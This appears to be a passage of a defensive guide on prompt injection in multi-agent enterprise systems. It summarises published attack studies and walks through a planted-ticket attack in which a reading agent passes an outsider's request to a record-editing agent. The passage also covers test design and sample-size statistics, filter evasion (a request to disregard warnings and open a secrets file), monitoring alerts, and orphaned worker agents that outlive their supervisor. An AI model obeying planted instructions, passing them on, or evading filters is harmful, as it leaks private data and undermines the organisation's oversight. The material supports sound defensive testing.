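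The way a company divides work among agents can matter as much as the model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 harmful browser tasks. Working alone, it completed 10% of them. When an orchestrator and two specialists shared the work, all running the same model, they completed 38%, because each specialist saw only a harmless-looking step. But a single worker that returned to the orchestrator after every action completed only 3%. The attacker was a malicious user, so the exact figures don't apply to planted text.

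### Why the rates don't transfer

The studies don't agree on what a success is.

| Study | How the attack arrives | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | User input, tool outputs or agents' messages | An agent acts outside its scope | 16–48%, by type of attack |
| Naik and colleagues | Text in a database | Private data reaches the attacker's email address | 0% to about 25% |
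| *Can CaMeLs Talk?* | Text in tool outputs | The agents carry out the attacker's task | 0–36.1% |
| Hagag and colleagues | A malicious user's request | The agents finish a harmful browser task | 3–38% |

An agent that looks up private data but emails it to the wrong address would count as a success in the first row and a failure in the second. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that existing studies differ so much in their agents, attacks and criteria that they establish only a partial reduction in risk.

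Attackers in tests also differ from real ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against single agents running 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Contestants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack, but they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Most benchmarks instead use fixed templates, according to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), so they don't measure what a persistent person can do.

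A low attack success rate can also mean that the agents perform poorly at their tasks. *ACIArena* (2026) found systems that seemed robust because they failed to carry out instructions of any kind. This may also explain why attacks on the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, since the model completed just 28% of ordinary tasks.

A commercial platform adds its own hidden prompts, routing, filters and permissions, and vendors change these with each release. *SoK* notes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model, protocol and roles. A company therefore can't assume that an attack success rate reported in a paper applies to Now Assist or Copilot Studio, but it can use the paper's methods to test its own deployment.

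### A test for one's own system

**1. A test copy without real data.** The test copy should use settings cloned from production rather than those of a fresh instance. New ServiceNow instances have a safer default for access to agents than upgraded ones, so a fresh instance could pass a test that production would fail. The copy should have invented records in place of the real ones, test users with the same roles as real staff, and a test mailbox that receives all outgoing mail. Each invented private record should contain a unique string, so that a search will show where its contents have gone.

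**2. Every field that outsiders can write to should contain a test marker.** The inventory of routes lists these fields. Each marker should contain an instruction to make a visible but harmless change, such as writing a code into a test record, that the agent reading it can make only with another agent's help. Each field should have a different code. Testing only one field isn't safe, because the others may behave differently. *LivePI* (2026) found that injections through group chats worked on all five models tested, while those in email succeeded only 2–20% of the time.

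A test also needs several wordings of the injected text. In Naik and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1 where the attacker didn't know the database's structure, texts that only demanded a fixed output format almost never worked. Texts that combined this demand with other pressure worked once in 10 to 17 runs. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) includes demonstrations of attacks between agents, which can help testers who have never built such an attack.

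A model may follow an instruction to produce a harmless marker more readily than an instruction to steal something. Some test runs should therefore attempt the attacker's real goal with invented data, for example by copying a fake private ticket into a fake customer's ticket.

**3. Tests should use requests that staff really make.** "Categorize this ticket" is a better test than a request that mentions security, which could make the model more cautious. Some test conversations should continue for several turns, because planted text may not take effect until a later message, as happened in the calendar attack on Gemini.

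Two kinds of control run make the results easier to interpret. In one, the test user directly asks for the change requested in the marker, which shows whether the agents can make it. The other contains no marker and shows how often ordinary work succeeds. Planted text can do damage just by disrupting that work. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, a forged approval hidden in a document never got an unsafe action through, but it caused the reviewing agent to block about half of the legitimate tasks.

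**4. Repeating each test from a clean start.** Text left over from one run can affect the next, so each repeat should begin in a new conversation, with the records restored and any agent memory cleared.

**5. Count three outcomes separately.** Take them from the logs and the records, not from the agent's final answer, which may omit what the agent did. Suppose Larkfield runs one everyday request 300 times with a marker in the ticket description:

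| Outcome | Runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Read**: the marker entered the Ticket Sorter's prompt | 290 | The other 10 runs tested nothing |
| **Passed on**: another agent received the marker's request | 36 | The Ticket Sorter usually ignored it |
| **Carried out**: a tool made the change | 0 | Something stopped all 36 requests |

A count of successful attacks alone would show zero. The middle row shows that the reading agent does get fooled, and that Larkfield depends on whatever stopped the 36 requests. If an approver who knew about the test stopped them, the result is weak evidence of how Larkfield would handle a real attack.

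The last barrier also needs its own test, because only 36 requests reached it. Testers can assume that the reading agent has already failed and send the marker's request straight to the Record Editor in the Ticket Sorter's name. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* did something similar by replacing its reviewing agent with a program that forged every approval. All the unsafe actions ran when there were no further checks, but none ran when the system used a signed token and an independent policy check. When the attacker also held the signing key, the signature alone stopped none of the actions, while the policy check still stopped them all. An ordinary end-to-end test would not have shown this difference.

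### How many runs are enough

If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence (one-sided):

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 runs this is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. With more runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same result as the formula. The last column below shows what that rate would mean if an attacker filed 100 tickets.

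| Runs without a success | Highest plausible rate | Chance that at least one of 100 tickets works at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Twenty clean runs therefore provide very little reassurance. Published results can have the same weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that the *OMNI-LEAK* attack failed in all five runs against agents protected by CaMeL. That result alone is compatible with a success rate of 45%. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, because it keeps outside text from adding steps to an agent's plan.

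The same formula applies to each stage. In the Larkfield example, no request got past the last barrier in 36 tries, so that barrier's failure rate could be as high as 8%. If a new model made the Ticket Sorter pass on every marker, up to 8% of planted requests might succeed, and the 300 clean runs would not have ruled that out.

The calculation treats the runs as independent and covers only what Larkfield tested. An attacker will use whichever wording works best. If the 300 runs were split evenly among five wordings, the limit for any one of them is about 5%, because each would have had only 60 runs.

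An attack that succeeds only once in 500 attempts can still be serious. Naik and colleagues point out that at that rate, a company of 100 people could leak data within five days. If each person makes one request a day that reads the planted text, the chance of at least one leak in that time is 63%.

A single successful attack in testing proves that the route exists, and the company should close it rather than debate the exact success rate. It should also be careful about calling a partial fix effective. If successes fall from 6 in 300 runs to 2 in 300, a drop at least that large would happen about one time in seven even if the fix did nothing.

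The tests need repeating after every model change, platform release, or addition of an agent or tool. The markers need updating too, because attackers keep finding new methods. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defenses whose reported attack success rate had been zero. They have released their contest's test environment, without most of the attack texts, so that others can try their own attacks on any model.

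### What injection filters catch and miss

Paul and Nandy placed a filter at every boundary between agents. It checked each message's format and length and used a small classifier to detect instructions. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 43% to 9.5%, but the rate for attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%. One possible reason is that requests between agents are supposed to contain instructions, so a classifier that detects instructions can't distinguish a planted request from a normal one.

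Their filter also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If Larkfield's agents exchanged 2,000 messages a day, that would be 46 false alarms. Someone has to review these, or customers' tickets will get stuck.

Paul and Nandy report that the filter, combined with message signing, narrower tool access and a monitor for unusual communication, reduced the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their figures for the four groups average only about 3.2%, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The benefit they attribute to signing is also surprising, since a fooled agent still produces a genuine signature. A company shouldn't expect to reproduce these results by buying the same four features.

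Filters can miss fairly obvious attacks. Qiao and colleagues tested a publicly available classifier with a request that told the agent to disregard earlier warnings and open a secrets file. The classifier put the probability of an injection at zero, and the agent read the file in 4 of 5 runs. The same classifier caught a cruder request that also asked the agent to send the file to a suspicious web address.

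A filter can work well against the one kind of claim it targets. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* describes an observer, a model that removes false claims of prior approval. It removed 97% of them and left clean text alone, and the system blocked 7% of legitimate tasks, down from 49%. But the reviewing agent then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, up from none. The observer had removed the forged approvals, which had been a warning sign. This filter would probably also miss a plain request to copy one ticket into another, since such a request contains no claim of approval.

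These results suggest filtering outside text where it first enters, before any agent can reword it, and alerting someone whenever the filter finds an attack instead of silently cleaning the text. AppOmni's demonstration succeeded with ServiceNow's protection on, so testers should run their markers with the filter both on and off. If the attack works in 10% of runs without the filter and 1% with it, the company knows it is relying on a filter that an attacker can practice against.

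### One trace across all the agents

A separate log for each agent makes a second-order injection hard to see. The Ticket Sorter's log shows a ticket and a request for help, and the Record Editor's log shows an ordinary update. To connect them, every user request needs an identifier that follows it through each call to an agent or tool. The combined trace should record:

- the user's original words, or the event that started the agents
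- every record the agents read, and who wrote it
- every request between agents, in full
- every tool call, with its inputs, the account it used and any approval
- every field the agents wrote

Platforms may not record a call between agents in both agents' logs. Zenity Labs found that when one Copilot Studio agent called another, the call appeared only in the calling agent's activity tab. The owner of a support mailbox could therefore check the mail agent's activity and see no sign of the emails that a colleague's agent had sent through it.

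That finding dates from 2025, and Microsoft has neither publicly confirmed that it still holds nor announced a fix. A maker can check by connecting two test agents, having one call the other, and opening both activity tabs. If the called agent's tab is still empty, the company has to collect the logs of every agent that can call it, and should also check the records of the mail server or database that carried out the action.

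The trace will contain private data and planted text, so the company should limit access to it. An agent that summarizes the trace for the security team will also read the attacker's instructions, so it should have no tools that can change anything or send data out. The company should keep traces for a long time, because a planted instruction can take effect weeks after someone files the ticket.

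### Alerts worth setting

AppOmni recommends comparing the initial task with the tools the agents used to complete it. This comparison suits automation because a request to categorize a ticket, for example, should need only a tool that reads tickets and one that sets the category. Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so ordinary code should make the comparison and send people only the exceptions.

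The alerts below follow from how the two-ticket attack works. Nobody has published a test of them against it.

| Alert when… | Would it notice the two-ticket attack? | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The agents use a tool that this kind of request doesn't normally need | Yes, because categorizing doesn't require editing a description | New or unusual requests |
| A reading agent calls a powerful agent it has never called before | Only if such calls aren't part of normal work | New workflows |
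| An agent opens a private record that the user didn't mention | Yes | Tasks that involve related tickets |
| Text from a private record appears where an outsider can read it | Yes, unless an agent has reworded it | Standard phrases used in many tickets |
| One author's text leads to several refused actions | Not on the first attempt | Badly written tickets |

Alerting only on unusual calls misses many attacks. Paul and Nandy modeled which agents should send messages to which others and flagged departures from the pattern. Used on its own, this cut cascading attacks from 28% to 4.5%, but indirect attacks fell only from 43% to 38% and inter-agent attacks from 31% to 24%. An attack that follows a permitted route doesn't look unusual in such a model, so alerts also have to be based on what the user asked for.

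Most monitoring detects an action only after it has happened. An agent can copy a ticket in seconds, so for role assignments and other serious actions, the check has to run before the tool does. For less serious actions, an alert shortens the time an attacker has to read the stolen text or use a changed record.

### Responding to a suspected attack

The security team should deactivate every agent on the route, not just the one that raised the alert. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", worker agents that keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor. The team should also cancel queued and scheduled tasks, and turn off the triggers that start agents when a record changes. It should suspend the account used to write the text, and the web form or mailbox if the author was anonymous. Larkfield should practice this in its test copy and check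 the logs to confirm that everything has stopped.

Before anyone edits a record, the team should save the trace, the affected records and their change histories. A change history may hold the only copy of planted text that the attack overwrote.

To find every copy of the planted text, the team can use the trace to list everything that any agent wrote after reading the first ticket, then everything that other agents wrote after reading those records, and so on. The list should include notes, sent emails and documents. Searching for the attacker's exact words is less useful because it will find the original ticket and any direct quotations but miss versions that an agent has summarized or translated. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies text that spreads through ordinary reading and writing tasks that people have authorized, without any messages between agents, so the search should also cover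 agents that never call each other.

Agents' memories also need checking, because starting a new conversation doesn't necessarily clear injected instructions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests how instructions injected in one session carry over into later ones. A model that refuses a planted instruction may still leave it in memory. In *Bad Memory*, GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction to a different file, where someone who cleaned only the original location would have missed it.

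Software can speed up the search for injected text, but investigators shouldn't rely on it alone. *PI-Hunter* (2026) identified 83–92% of the sources of injected text in one benchmark, depending on the type of attack, so it missed up to 17%. People or ordinary scripts should remove the text, because an agent asked to remove it has to read it first. Moving the text to a place that no agent can read is better than deleting it, since investigators may still need it.

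**Revoking credentials** covers every token, key and password that the agents used or could have read, including any the attacker may have copied. The team has to separately revoke any tokens that agents obtained through an exchange, or wait for them to expire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that a change of permissions must interrupt tasks in progress. An agent that checks its permissions only at the start of a task could otherwise keep using access that has been withdrawn.

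If the agents assigned the attacker a role or created an account for them, removing it is the first step in the response, because an attacker with an administrator account can undo the other steps.

The team should **reverse the changes**, using the trace to identify which records the agents altered and the change history to find the old values. Restoring an entire backup is simpler, but it can bring back the planted text and erase legitimate work. The team should also check for downstream effects, such as a payment that went out or a technician who acted on a false service record.

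Nobody can reverse a disclosure. If private text reached a customer's ticket, access logs may show whether the customer opened it, and the company may have to notify the people whose data leaked. The same applies to anything sent by email.

Before restarting the agents, the company should close the route the attack used and reproduce the attack in its test copy of the deployment, with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's request. It should then keep this test in its regular test set and run it enough times to show that the fix works.
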